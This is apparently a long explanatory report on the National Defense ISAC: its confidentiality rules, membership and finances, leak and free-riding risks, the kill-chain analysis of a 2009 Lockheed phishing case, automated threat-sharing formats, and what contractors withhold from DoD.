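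The shop may receive the email while he waits for an answer. CISA's guide allows different labels for different parts of a document, so the engine manufacturer could have labeled the indicators GREEN and only the account of the incident AMBER, which would have let him warn the shop that afternoon. The shop still wouldn't learn who had discovered the campaign, so it would have to rely on the radar company's word.

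### A rival for the same contract

A competitor might read the report while both companies are bidding for an engine contract. Under terms like those in ENISA's sample, the competitor's security staff may use the report only for security. They may not give it to the bid team or mention the break-in to the customer. The need-to-know rule also bars them from sharing the report with salespeople.

It would be hard to prove that someone broke this rule. If a manager hears about the incident over lunch and adjusts the bid, there may be no written trace. The source can protect itself better by leaving out whatever a competitor could use. Analysts at other companies need the server's address, but not the name of the bid whose files the attackers were looking for. For antitrust reasons, FS-ISAC bans members from discussing prices, sales terms and company plans. A company that still feels exposed can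 send a RED message to a few chosen people or, if the portal allows it, report anonymously.

The competitor may also gain less than it seems to, because the contractor has to report the break-in to DoD within 72 hours anyway if it affected covered defense information.

### A shared security vendor

Many companies pay an outside firm to monitor their networks, and competitors often use the same one. Under CISA's guidance, a company may not give AMBER information to its security vendor without the source's permission. CISA reasons that the vendor could pass the information to its other clients, who could pass it to theirs, until AMBER meant the same as GREEN.

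This is awkward for a company whose vendor runs the mail filter, since it can't block an address without telling the vendor what to block. The problem affects small contractors most, and McMahon expected them to need such vendors. FS-ISAC solves it by letting members share AMBER information with a service provider contractually bound to keep it confidential. Under TLP, the source can allow the same for a single report. CISA offers sample wording that lets recipients inform their security providers but forbids those providers from using the information for other clients.

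ND-ISAC's public rule has no exception for vendors. Its agreement may contain one. A vendor could also join, since membership is open to companies that provide critical services to the industry. Either way, the vendor can usually do its job without knowing which company supplied the warning.

### An employee who changes firms

An analyst who leaves the engine manufacturer still knows about break-ins at a dozen other companies. ENISA's sample makes each company responsible for its own staff. If a company leaves the exchange, its duties continue for five years, but the sample has no separate clause for an employee who resigns. Her employment contract may still cover what she learned at work.

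The NSIE's personal acknowledgment looks useful here because the representative signed it as an individual. But the 2001 guide doesn't specify how long the obligation lasted, including whether it continued after the representative changed jobs.

FS-ISAC concentrates on access. A member must report immediately when someone with an account leaves, and users may not share their login details. This prevents a former employee from reading new reports, but it doesn't affect the ones they have already read. If the analyst moves to another member of ND-ISAC, she gets access again under her new employer's agreement, but she still may not tell her new colleagues about a RED conversation from her old job.

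### What enforces the rules

ND-ISAC doesn't publish the penalties for breaking its agreement, but the ENISA and FS-ISAC documents give an idea of the options. ENISA's sample allows the injured company to ask a court for an injunction, because money may not make up for the harm. An injunction can stop a threatened leak or limit one that has begun, but a competitor that has already read the information will still know it.

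An exchange can also expel a member. Switzerland's exchange expels members for breaching its agreement, according to ENISA. FS-ISAC's published rules mention expulsion only for breaking its antitrust policy, and require binding arbitration for other disputes. The parties must normally keep the arbitration secret, so outsiders wouldn't know how often it happens.

Penalizing a leak requires finding out who leaked, which is difficult when several hundred analysts have read the same report. A leak may also be accidental, and a non-disclosure agreement doesn't prevent accidents. Bakis and Wang describe a regional sharing group in Massachusetts, the Advanced Cyber Security Center, whose more skilled members feared that others would expose information through poor security habits. That fear was enough to weaken their trust.

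Day to day, members probably depend more on what they know about each other. The National Communications System concluded that the NSIE's agreements and levels offered some protection, but that trust among the representatives was the critical factor. Messenger's interviewees also thought legal deterrents were necessary but not enough. They relied most on having seen how a person behaved in difficult situations, including how that person treated other people's secrets. A respected colleague's recommendation could help a newcomer gain some initial trust.

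A company that depends on its peers' warnings has a practical reason to keep them confidential. If its peers suspect it of leaking, they can send their next reports to fewer companies or leave out details, even without proof. ND-ISAC's public pages don't mention any member that has broken the agreement, but an organization built on confidentiality might not announce a breach.

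## Who may join, who pays, and how size affects trust

Almost any company with a part in US defense work may apply to join ND-ISAC, even though its rules depend on members trusting each other. ND-ISAC's *Who Can Join?* lists as eligible companies that do business with DoD directly or indirectly, subcontractors and critical suppliers, and companies whose services the industry depends on. The last category is any organization whose services "may be critical" to one of the others, which, read broadly, could include an electricity company or a bank.

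Membership extends beyond weapons makers. In 2024 ND-ISAC described defense contractors as its core and listed finance, health, information technology, communications and chemicals among the other industries that take part. It doesn't publish a list of members. The closest substitute is the DIB SCC membership list in CISA's *Defense Industrial Base Sector*, which includes JPMorgan Chase, Microsoft and the energy company NextEra alongside Lockheed Martin and L3Harris. But a company can belong to the council without belonging to ND-ISAC, so the list shows only what kinds of companies take an interest.

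Eligible companies start by filling out a "membership inquiry", which implies that ND-ISAC reviews applicants. ND-ISAC doesn't publish what any review covers or whether an existing member has to sponsor the applicant. Its eligibility list doesn't mention foreign ownership, although the *Defense Industrial Base Sector Coordinating Council Charter* (2024) bars companies under a foreign power's control from that council. DSIE presumably has stricter rules, but they aren't public.

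Admission to the telecommunications industry's ISAC was more open. In 2001, according to the National Communications System, any organization could apply and any participant could nominate one. Officials judged candidates by the value they would bring. Even an organization that only wanted warnings by email needed a letter of recommendation from an existing member or participant.

### Dues, spending and staff

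Members pay for almost everything. ND-ISAC's tax filing for 2024, which the data site Siviq reproduces, shows $2,914,000 in membership dues and no grants or contributions. Cybersecurity services brought in another $19,000. Events lost about $168,000, so total revenue was lower than dues.

ProPublica's *National Defense Information Sharing And Analysis Center* has the figures for each year since the merger. These are the full years, in millions of dollars:

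| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or loss | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.20 | 1.91 | 0.28 | 2.58 |
| 2019 | 2.04 | 2.73 | −0.69 | 1.88 |
| 2020 | 2.22 | 2.17 | 0.06 | 1.94 |
| 2021 | 2.60 | 1.88 | 0.71 | 2.65 |
| 2022 | 3.03 | 2.10 | 0.92 | 3.58 |
| 2023 | 2.76 | 2.35 | 0.41 | 3.93 |
| 2024 | 2.76 | 2.18 | 0.59 | 4.51 |

By the end of 2024, ND-ISAC had reserves to cover about two years of spending. It could lose several large members without having to cut services immediately, and it didn't need government money that might come with conditions.

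Pay and benefits made up about 80% of its spending that year. It had eight employees, the same number as in 2021, according to Intellispect, another site that republishes tax filings. Shirley was still executive director in 2024 and received about $413,000, including benefits. The largest outside contract, presumably for the members' portal, was for $228,200 and went to Cyware, which sells threat-sharing software.

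Most of the ISAC's analysis must come from its members' own analysts, who number in the hundreds. Eight employees are too few to analyze attacks on a whole industry, and only one of the five highest-paid had "analyst" in her title.

The dues schedule is not public. If ND-ISAC still had the roughly 140 members it reported in 2023, they paid an average of about $21,000 each in 2024. That may not be what a typical member pays, because other ISACs charge by size. The Center for Internet Security, which runs the ISAC for state and local governments, lists its prices in *Upholding U.S. SLTT Resilience with Affordable Services*. A government with an annual budget under $25 million pays at most $1,495 a year, and one with a budget over $1 billion pays $29,995. If ND-ISAC has a similar scale, a machine shop pays far less than the average and Lockheed Martin far more. A flat fee of $21,000 would keep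 out many small suppliers.

Members that pay more may not get more votes. The 2024 filing describes one class of voting members, each with one vote in electing directors, and a class of non-voting members or affiliates. It doesn't specify who belongs to the non-voting class. If most small suppliers do, they have little formal say.

The filings list ND-ISAC as a 501(c)(4), the tax category for social welfare organizations, but it describes itself as a 501(c)(6) business association. The reason for the mismatch is unclear, though the mismatch doesn't affect who pays.

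### From 70 companies to about 140

In March 2016, DSIE had 70 member companies with a combined annual revenue of over $1.16 trillion, or nearly $17 billion each on average. The total covers all of their business, including civilian products such as General Electric's medical scanners, so it doesn't measure how much defense work they did.

The latest public count is from July 2023, when Shirley (2023) put ND-ISAC's membership at about 140 in a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the security standards contractors must meet. That is double the 2016 figure, which counted only DSIE, the contractors' original group. The 2023 figure counts the wider organization around it, so the increase doesn't show that DSIE itself grew.

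Growth may have slowed since. Income from dues and services was $3.06 million in 2022, $2.90 million in 2023 and $2.93 million in 2024. In May 2024 DoD encouraged "all DIB companies" to join ND-ISAC, the coordinating council and DoD's own cybersecurity programs, but this had no obvious effect on that year's income. If dues for small companies are low, a fair number of them could still have joined without raising income noticeably.

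ND-ISAC reaches a tiny share of the industry. Its 140 members would be fewer than one in 500 of the 80,000 contractors that DoD's incident reporting rule might cover. DoD's free voluntary program is about nine times as large, with the 1,300 companies that Host reported. ND-ISAC's share is probably larger when measured by contract value, since some of its members are among DoD's largest suppliers.

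### What happened when the NSIE grew

The NSIE offers the best record of how growth affects a group like this. It had ten companies in 1991 and twelve in 1995, and eleven more joined after it opened in 1997 to the rest of the president's telecommunications advisory committee. The National Communications System concluded in 2001 that the larger membership had not eroded trust or stopped companies from sharing information, but the representatives still worried that the model might not work with a much larger membership.

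This conclusion deserves some caution because the National Communications System provided the NSIE's secretariat, so it was partly judging its own work. Its guide also doesn't measure trust or the amount of sharing. All the newcomers belonged to the same advisory committee, so they were hardly strangers. Participation also grew less than membership, since some of the eleven never took part and others did so "only sporadically". The additions should have brought the total to 23, but the March 2001 list has only 19 companies. Mergers or departures may explain the difference.

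The NSIE also tried to keep its meetings small. Original members had two seats each, while companies that joined in 1997 got one. The NSIE still gave permanent invitations to two outsiders, MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University's computer emergency response team, because of what they contributed.

The guide observes that once a company had decided to join, its representative decided whether to take part. Representatives who saw no value in the meetings stopped coming. Some companies then sent someone else, and others stopped participating.

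ND-ISAC has about 140 members, roughly seven times as many as the NSIE had in 2001. The NSIE's experience doesn't show that its rules would work for a group that large, and ND-ISAC doesn't rely on them alone. It has a portal, so members don't all have to meet in person, and it keeps DSIE as a smaller group inside the larger one.

### The arithmetic of leaks

Members of such a group might worry about its size because each additional company that receives a report raises the chance of a leak. Suppose each company has a 0.5% chance of leaking the report, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* companies keep it secret is 0.995ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

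| Companies that receive the report | Group of about that size | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The NSIE in 1991 | 5% |
| 70 | DSIE in 2016 | 30% |
| 140 | ND-ISAC in 2023 | 50% |
| 1,300 | DoD's voluntary program in 2026 | Over 99% |

The 0.5% figure is invented, since there is no public data on leaks from ND-ISAC. It is probably too high, because if 140 companies all received the same 100 reports a year, about half of the reports would leak and companies would soon stop sharing them. But the risk of a leak grows with membership at any plausible rate. To bring that risk back to 5% with 140 members, each company would have to be about 14 times less likely to leak.

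Real leaks aren't independent. A break-in at the company that hosts the portal could expose every report, whether the group had ten members or 140. The risk also varies by member. A company where 50 people read the reports has more chances to leak than one with a single reader, and a contractor with a large security department may protect them better than a shop with none. Growth could also make each member less careful, because people may feel less obliged to protect a company they have never dealt with.

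The consequences of a leak vary too. A leaked server address might only prompt the attacker to rent another server, while a leaked account of a successful break-in could embarrass the company that shared it. DoD's program can be larger partly because its reports don't name the source, so a leak is less likely to harm the company behind the report. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of growth. Each new member could discover the next attack, and warnings can protect one more company.

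A source can reduce the risk by sharing with fewer companies. In this example, a RED message to five companies has a 2.5% chance of leaking, however large ND-ISAC becomes. DSIE gives its members a smaller audience for their reports on advanced attacks. But companies left out don't get the warning, even if the attacker has already chosen them as targets.

ND-ISAC's working groups are also smaller circles of members. ND-ISAC's *Working Groups* lists 14, on subjects such as cloud security, insider threats and artificial intelligence. Each has its own space on the portal, and the board must approve new groups. They seem to select people by interest and expertise more than by trust. For example, the group on preventing data loss wants experts from companies that already have a prevention program, but it also welcomes attorneys.

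### Free riding

A company can also join, read everyone else's reports and never send one. Economists call this free riding, and two well-known papers examine it in ISACs.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modeled two companies that each decide how much to spend on security. What one company learns from its spending can also protect the other if shared. In the model, sharing lets each company reach the same level of security for less money, so both spend less. Whether they end up more secure depends on how much they cut. But each company would prefer to receive information without giving any, and the arrangement breaks down unless something rewards sharing or penalizes withholding.

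A simplified example with invented numbers shows the temptation. Two companies each need $10 million of protection. When they share information, each gets 40% of the benefit of the other's spending, but sharing costs a company $0.5 million in staff time, legal review and the risk of a leak.

| | Engine company's cost | Radar company's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | $7.6 million | $7.6 million |
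| Only the radar company shares | $6 million | $10.5 million |
| Neither shares | $10 million | $10 million |

When both share, each spends about $7.1 million on security and gets the equivalent of another $2.9 million from its partner. If the engine company stops sharing, the radar company has to buy all $10 million of its own protection. The engine company then benefits from 40% of that larger sum and needs to spend only $6 million. The radar company is now paying $0.5 million to help a partner that gives nothing back, so it soon stops sharing as well, and both end up worse off than when they both shared.

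Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, added competition between two companies that sell rival products, set their prices, and choose how much to invest in security and how much information to share. Customers care about security, and sharing has a downside because information may leak. In this model, sharing and investment reinforce each other, whereas in the earlier one shared information partly replaces a company's own spending. They also found that sharing is worth more when the two products are close substitutes, and that larger companies gain more from it.

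Those results may help explain why large, competing contractors founded DSIE. But the model only loosely fits the defense industry, where contractors sell mainly to one customer, which sets security requirements in its contracts and often chooses a single winner. Both models also have only two companies, so each would soon notice if the other stopped sharing, but it is much harder to notice when one of 140 members stops.

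The telecommunications ISAC dealt with the problem openly. In 2001, it required its members and participants to contribute to the center and use its database regularly. In return, they could see threat intelligence and the database itself. Subscribers didn't have to do either, but they received only email warnings and public material.

ND-ISAC doesn't publish any minimum amount of information that members must share. Dues pay for the staff and the portal, but a company can pay them for years without reporting an attack. The custom of naming sources may help, because members can see who sends useful reports and who never does. A company that wants its peers' help during a crisis therefore has reason to contribute. DSIE's selectivity could also encourage sharing if its members take a company's record into account, though its criteria aren't public. The NSIE's inactive members are the closest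 real example of free riding, but an imperfect one, because a company that never sends a representative doesn't learn much either.

A supplier that shares no warnings of its own may also do less harm than the models imply, because warnings don't run out when another company uses them. If a machine shop blocks a hostile server because of the radar company's report, the radar company loses nothing, and its drawings on the shop's computers are safer. The main drawback for the radar company is the added risk of a leak.

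### Small companies

ND-ISAC offers small members some of what a large contractor's security department provides. They can get mentoring from mature security teams, training for analysts, shared services and help with DoD's contract rules. ND-ISAC also arranges discounts on email protection and on continuous monitoring of security risks.

Other resources are free to companies that haven't joined, including CyberAssist, a collection of material on cyber protections and regulations. According to ND-ISAC's *About CyberAssist*, the coordinating council formed the task force behind it in 2019 for companies and suppliers of varying sizes. A machine shop that mainly wants to understand the rules may not need to pay dues. Membership adds the threat reports and the chance to ask an experienced analyst what to do about them.

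DoD's cybersecurity rules may be a strong reason to join ND-ISAC. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program would require many contractors to pass an outside assessment. When DoD suspended the program's next phase in July 2026, ND-ISAC reminded companies that the underlying security requirements still applied and invited them to join. But the suspension may make membership less urgent for a small company that wanted help preparing for an assessment.

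Small members also produce material that others use. Their working group consulted small companies across the industry and some assessors, then wrote a guide to choosing a CMMC assessor, which ND-ISAC released in 2024. The group also focuses on practices for companies with limited resources. ND-ISAC's *Securing Small Business Manufacturing Supply Chain Resource Handbook* (2025) covers such practices for shops that make parts to a customer's drawings, and its TLP:CLEAR label lets anyone share it.

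Giddens (2023), a presentation on the handbook, lists risks that a large contractor's security team might overlook. Some shops run outdated operating systems because their machines won't work with newer ones. Workers carry files across the shop floor on USB drives. A shop may also have to pass a customer's data to its own suppliers. Allison Giddens, who helps lead the working group, is president of operations at Win-Tech, a small manufacturer.

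The working group also gives small companies a way to comment on policy. The comments that accompanied Shirley's 2023 letter showed NIST which objections came from small businesses. These businesses argued that they couldn't afford consultants to interpret the security standard, that consultants might get it wrong anyway, and that an all-or-nothing test could discourage small companies from trying. They proposed a sliding scale that would give credit for partial compliance.

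Small companies have also gained a place in the leadership. DSIE's board in 2017 consisted entirely of large contractors, but Giddens was a director of ND-ISAC by 2023 and its treasurer in 2024, according to ProPublica.

It is harder to tell whether small members contribute much threat information. ND-ISAC claims that "members of all sizes" share it, but doesn't publish figures by size or even the number of small members. A shop without a security analyst will probably receive many more reports than it sends, and may not notice an intruder at all. But if an attacker tries the shop before its customers, a suspicious email that an employee forwards to the portal could be the first warning anyone gets, even if an analyst at another company has to work out what it means.

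## What members share with each other

ND-ISAC members share lists of malicious addresses, describe how attackers work, compare defenses and security products, and advise each other on DoD's rules. ND-ISAC doesn't publish how much of each they share, but its working groups and public statements give an idea of the range.

| What members share | Example | Who can use it | How long it stays useful |
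|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | The address of a hostile server | Any company that can block an address or search its logs | Hours to weeks |
| Attackers' methods | How an intruder hides a program inside a conference form | Companies whose analysts can write their own detection rules | Months to years |
| Defensive measures | A mail rule that stopped a campaign, or one that also blocked customers' invoices | Companies with similar systems | Until attackers adapt or the systems change |
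| Experience with security products | Settings that make a log search faster | Companies that own the product or may buy it | Until the vendor changes it |
| Advice on DoD's security rules | How to choose an assessor | Contractors under those rules, especially small ones | Until DoD changes the rules |

The lifetimes are rough estimates. An attacker who doesn't know that anyone is watching may keep the same server for months.

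Indicators were probably DSIE's main product for years. In 2016, board member Jay Weinstein said DSIE planned to expand its services "beyond indicators of compromise" and to share its intelligence with similar groups.

Information about defenses can be more sensitive than an address. McMahon's slides from about 2011 list "increased OPSEC risks" among the problems of sharing. OPSEC (operational security) here means keeping attackers from learning what the defenders know. An attacker who finds out which mail rule stopped a campaign can write the next email to avoid it.

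Contractors that compete for the same work often buy the same security products, so they can save each other some trial and error. ND-ISAC has described a group for users of Splunk, which companies use to search their logs. The group's members wanted to share configurations because they found the available training "rather light on content". Another group surveyed members each year about their tools. Neither group is on ND-ISAC's current list of groups, so both may be inactive.

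Advice on DoD's rules can suddenly become outdated, though advice on the underlying security requirements should last longer. ND-ISAC's guide to choosing a CMMC assessor was little more than two years old when DoD suspended the program's next phase. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reported in September that the department was reviewing contractors' comments before changing the program.

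### Why a method outlasts an address

Attackers can replace a server more easily than a working set of tools, but they tend to reuse both. The Lockheed Martin analysts Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011) based a theory of defense on this habit, arguing in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* that each reused part gives defenders another chance to recognize the intruder.

Their paper divides an intrusion into seven stages and calls the sequence a "kill chain", after the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it. The intruder has to complete every stage, so defenders can stop the intrusion by blocking any one of them.

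The paper also sorts indicators into three types. Atomic indicators, such as an internet address, can't be divided without losing their meaning. Computed indicators, such as a file's hash, are calculated from data in the incident. Behavioral indicators combine the other two to describe an intruder's method precisely enough to search for it. For example, an intruder might contact a certain server at a certain rate and then replace one backdoor with another.

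The paper illustrates its argument with three emails that Lockheed Martin received in March 2009. The first, on March 3, went to five employees and appeared to come from someone at the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics. The attached PDF displayed a real form from the institute's website. It also contained code to install a backdoor through a flaw in Adobe's software that Adobe had disclosed but not yet patched.

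The second email arrived the next day from the same account but through a different internet address. It went to different employees and advertised a missile defense conference, but it contained the same hidden program.

On March 23 a third email arrived from a new account, with the subject "Celebrities Without Makeup". The attached PowerPoint file used a flaw that neither Microsoft nor Lockheed knew about. Microsoft acknowledged the flaw ten days later and released a patch in May. Lockheed still stopped the email because other parts of the attack matched the earlier ones.

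This attack shows why it helps to know an attacker's method. The attacker hid the program with the same simple encryption in all three attachments but used a new key in the third. A rule that searched for the old key would have missed the third file, but a rule based on the encryption method could have caught it, because an 8-bit key has only 256 possible values and a scanner can try them all.

However, the case only partly supports the argument. The backdoor contacted the same server in all three attempts, so a list containing that address would have stayed useful for all 20 days. Three weeks is also too short to show that methods last for years, and the authors chose a case that their own company had handled successfully.

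A later intrusion at Lockheed shows more clearly what a list of addresses or files can miss. According to Dark Reading's *How Lockheed Martin's 'Kill Chain' Stopped SecurID Attack* (2013), someone entered the network in 2011 with a business partner's valid credentials, including the code from a login token. "We almost missed it," said Steve Adegbite, Lockheed's director of cybersecurity. The intruder set off alarms by trying to extract data in stages, including data unrelated to the real user's work. Another contractor could watch for the same behavior wherever the intruder logged in from. Adegbite said Lockheed lost no information, but this is the company's own account.

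### One intrusion, stage by stage

It is not publicly known whether Lockheed shared this case through DSIE. But suppose it had told other contractors everything it learned from the first two emails, and the third had gone to the radar manufacturer from the earlier examples. The table shows where each piece of information could have helped.

| Stage | What the attacker does | How shared information could help |
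|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconnaissance | Chooses the recipients and a subject | Knowing whom the attacker chose before could help the company warn similar employees, but a warning about conference emails wouldn't cover this one |
| 2. Weaponization | Hides the backdoor in a PowerPoint file | A description of the encryption method could expose the file when it arrives, despite the new key |
| 3. Delivery | Sends the file from a new account, through the internet address used on March 4 | The mail filter could block that internet address; the old sender's name would be useless |
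| 4. Exploitation | Uses the unknown PowerPoint flaw when someone opens the file | No patch exists, but another company's experience with a defense that limits what such code can do might help |
| 5. Installation | Installs the same backdoor as before | The backdoor's hash could let security software recognize it, and advice from other users of that software could help the company set it up properly |
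| 6. Command and control | Has the backdoor contact the same server | The firewall could block the server's address; a description of the backdoor's web requests would still work if the server changed |
| 7. Actions on objectives | Looks for files and copies them | An account of how another company noticed unusual downloads could limit the loss |

With only a list of addresses, the radar company could have stopped the attack at delivery or at command and control. If the attacker had changed both addresses, the company would have needed the hash or the descriptions of methods. Advice on DoD's rules isn't tied to one stage, but a company that follows the rules is more likely to have the logs and access controls that the other measures depend on.

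Suppose the radar company's filter blocks the email at delivery. Hutchins and colleagues recommend that the analyst still work out what would have happened next. If she opens the attachment on an isolated machine, she may discover the PowerPoint flaw and be able to warn other members days before Microsoft's public notice. This is why blocked attacks are worth reporting. Her warning would also be an example of what McMahon called members maturing "from consumers to producers".

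Contractors and officials adopted the kill chain as a common method, at least for a time. McMahon's slides mention workshops where government and industry used it to analyze attacks together.

### The portal and automated exchange

Analysts have had a shared portal since DSIE introduced one in 2008. By April 2015 DSIE was using a system from NC4, which also served the financial industry's ISAC and a federal cybersecurity office. DSIE's chairman, Wayne Boline, said in NC4's announcement that members could exchange information in real time "on all aspects of a cyber threat". He also attributed part of DSIE's success to personal relationships and confidentiality.

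NC4 is now called Celerium, and ND-ISAC appears to have changed suppliers. ND-ISAC's largest outside contract in 2024 was with Cyware. Cyware's *Empower Your ISAC Members with Real-Time Threat Intelligence*, a sales page linked to a 2026 conference, shows ND-ISAC's logo among those of its users. ND-ISAC's website doesn't name Cyware's product, so the logo is the best available evidence of what members use in 2026.

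The features Cyware advertises for ISACs include a space where analysts can investigate together and software that scores indicators, adds context and sends the most reliable ones directly to members' security tools. ND-ISAC may not use all of these features.

Automated exchange requires a common format. The usual one is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), which describes threats in a way that different companies' software can read. If the engine manufacturer reported a hostile server in STIX, the entry could contain:

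- the pattern to search for, in this case the server's address
- the date from which the indicator is valid, and optionally when it expires
- the company that created the entry, and a TLP label
- links to other entries, such as the malware involved, the attacker's method or a recommended response

The links let one report include both a short-lived address and a longer-lived description of the method. Companies can use the expiry date to decide when to stop blocking an address. If they never remove old ones, they may block an innocent business that has since rented the same server.

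The TAXII protocol (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) delivers these entries. A server holds collections of them, and a member's software regularly requests new ones. The software can then automatically add the address to the company's blocking rules. ND-ISAC takes part in automated indicator sharing but doesn't specify which formats it uses. STIX and TAXII are likely, since the Department of Homeland Security built its own automated program on them.

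Automation works best for addresses and hashes. STIX can also carry a description of a method, but an analyst may still have to turn it into a rule that works on the company's own systems. Because automation is fast, a mistaken indicator can reach every member's blocking rules before anyone checks it. McMahon's slides noted a shift "from information sharing to active blocking", but they also warned that companies might misjudge what a piece of information means.

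Small companies may have trouble with even the simple cases. The Center for Internet Security's *Threat Integration* cautions that using shared indicators can be very difficult. A machine shop may have no software that can receive a STIX feed and nobody to investigate when an address matches. The shop would benefit more from a security provider that does this work, if the rules on passing information to vendors allow it.

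### Meetings and mentoring

According to DSIE's 2017 press release, its two analyst conferences in 2016 had a combined attendance of more than 300, and a separate two-day summit drew over 60 security executives. ND-ISAC was still holding an annual executive summit in 2023, but attendance figures more recent than those in the press release don't seem to be public.

The technical exchange that DoD's DC3 (2026) held in April gives some idea of what contractors discuss in person. Two GE Aerospace speakers were scheduled to talk about OpenCTI, a program for organizing threat information, and about automating defenses. A ManTech speaker was scheduled to talk about the future of security operations centers, the teams that monitor company networks. ND-ISAC members may discuss actual attacks in more detail at their private meetings, since DoD isn't the host.

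Mentoring helps companies that can't yet use what other members share. ND-ISAC has described a working group that helps small and medium-sized members build teams for threat intelligence and incident response. These members can prepare for intrusions and borrow procedures from companies that already have such teams. That group, too, is missing from the current list, although ND-ISAC still offers mentoring as a benefit of membership. Shirley, the executive director, advised small companies in 2024 to find a "battle buddy", whether through ND-ISAC or elsewhere.

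### Working groups

In the working groups, members turn their experience into advice that others can reuse. The Cyber Analyst group develops standards for sharing threat information. The Red Team group works on simulated attacks, which companies use to test their own defenses. It may discuss how to automate those attacks and repeat them after a fix. The Insider Threat group reviews intelligence from members, focusing on risk "rather than any specific threat actor".

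The Artificial Intelligence group discusses what AI means for information security in the defense industry. It is probably one of the newer groups, because an undated version of ND-ISAC's list of groups doesn't include it. ND-ISAC's description of the group mentions opportunities and challenges but no particular projects, and it is unclear whether members share information about attacks on AI systems, information about attacks carried out with AI, or mainly advice on using AI safely at work.

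The best-documented project concerns Microsoft's cloud services. Wakeman (2023), in *Microsoft & National Defense ISAC Collaboration*, writes that executives at ND-ISAC's summit discussed how hard it was to run several separate cloud environments and work with outside partners. For example, a contractor might keep sensitive defense work in Microsoft's government cloud and other business in the commercial one, and some engineers would need access to both. The executives asked for a working group and a guide.

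According to ND-ISAC, members of the resulting group compared their practices, while Microsoft's staff answered questions and explained upcoming changes. The group's conclusions appeared in *Microsoft Reference Identity Architectures for the US Defense Industrial Base* (Wakeman, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023), a 46-page paper that anyone may share. Its contributors came from Microsoft, Lockheed Martin and ND-ISAC. Microsoft's involvement gave members access to people who knew the product well, but it also makes the paper a better guide to using Microsoft's services than to deciding whether to buy them.

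Other public guides cover secure software development and how to choose a managed service provider, an outside company that runs a client's computer systems. ND-ISAC's *Top 10 High Value Controls* lists security measures from the coordinating council's task force, some of them aimed specifically at advanced persistent threats.

### Evidence of benefit

Most of the evidence comes from people who helped run the organization. Jeff Troy of General Electric, a DSIE board member, said in 2016 that the exchange let his company act more nimbly. That same year, Weinstein called DSIE "the primary intelligence source for defense industry companies." Neither gave an example of an attack that a warning had stopped.

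Allison Giddens, who helped write the guide to CMMC assessors, said in ND-ISAC's announcement that small companies face "a blizzard of commercials" about certification. The guide, she said, came instead from peers whose only motive was to help others succeed. NIST lists that guide and the one on managed service providers among its resources for small businesses. The guides have therefore reached people outside ND-ISAC, but the listing is not evidence that they helped companies make better choices.

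ND-ISAC's income from dues and services stayed fairly steady from 2022 to 2024, which suggests that members as a whole found membership worth the cost. But they may value the contacts or the help with regulations as much as the threat warnings.

None of these statements includes a count of intrusions prevented. NC4 claimed in 2015 that its exchanges were "operationally proven in reducing cyber-attacks", but it gave no figures, and the claim covered all of its customers. A count would be hard to produce because, if the radar company blocks a hostile email after a member's warning, nobody knows whether an employee would have opened it or whether another defense would have caught it.

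ND-ISAC could ask members how often a shared indicator matched an attack on their own network, and how often it arrived before the same information from DoD or a commercial supplier. The answers would show whether members learn about attacks from each other first, though not how much damage the warnings prevented.

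## What members do not pass to the government, and why

Defense contractors must report some incidents to DoD, choose to report others, and apparently keep some information among themselves. The contract clause specifies what they must report, and DC3 publishes what it would like them to volunteer. Nobody publishes a list of what stays inside ND-ISAC, so it can only be inferred from the organization's rules and from statements by members and officials.

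ND-ISAC reserves AMBER and RED material for members, and its list of eligible organizations mentions no government agency, so DoD officials are excluded like any other non-members. This restricts the companies that receive a warning, but the public rules don't stop the company that wrote it from telling DoD the same thing.

Suppose the engine manufacturer from the earlier examples warns the radar manufacturer and other members about a phishing campaign. The engine manufacturer is free to tell DCISE as well, but the radar manufacturer needs the engine manufacturer's permission to pass the warning on. If the radar manufacturer then searches its own logs and finds that the attacker has copied covered defense information, its contract requires it to report the incident within 72 hours, even if other members object. That report describes the radar manufacturer's own incident and can probably leave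 out who supplied the warning. But if an investigator asked how the company discovered the intruder, it would be hard to answer fully without revealing the source.

An ISAC can also act as a go-between. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) describes how a group of companies can share information among themselves and have their ISAO submit it to the government. Some of what ND-ISAC's members find may reach officials this way without naming the source, but ND-ISAC doesn't publish how much.

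### What probably stays among peers

| Information | Why a company might keep it from DoD | Basis for the inference |
|---|---|---|
| The name of the company behind a warning | Officials could connect it with a security failure | Strong: ND-ISAC promises that nobody will name the source outside the group |
| Unfinished analysis | An early guess may be wrong and hard to take back | Moderate: ND-ISAC tells members that the context they discuss will go no further |
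| Incidents below the reporting threshold | Reporting takes staff time and may bring little in return | Weak: the contract doesn't require it, but DC3 asks for it and some contractors presumably comply |
| Gaps in compliance with DoD's security rules | An admission could support a fraud case | Moderate: ND-ISAC offers help with the rules, and a company can hardly get help without describing its problem |
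| Frank views of vendors | The vendor might hear of them, and DoD may buy from it too | Moderate: members have compared their security tools in working groups |

All five are inferences, and "keep" may be too strong a word for some of them because it implies deliberate withholding. An analyst who complains about a mail filter to a colleague at another company wouldn't think to send the complaint to DoD.

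Reporting some incidents may also change from voluntary to mandatory. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require certain companies to report incidents and ransom payments to the cybersecurity agency CISA. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which has been under White House review since October 1, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

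### The argument for holding back

The case for keeping some information from officials has three steps:

1. DoD is a contractor's customer and regulator, and may become its accuser.
2. What a company tells DoD can therefore cost it a contract, expose it to a lawsuit or become public.
3. So companies speak more freely when no officials are present.

On its public pages, ND-ISAC attributes its members' candor to the non-disclosure agreement and the practice of naming sources. It doesn't mention the absence of officials there, so this argument is an inference about why contractors might value a private channel.

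### Customer, regulator and accuser

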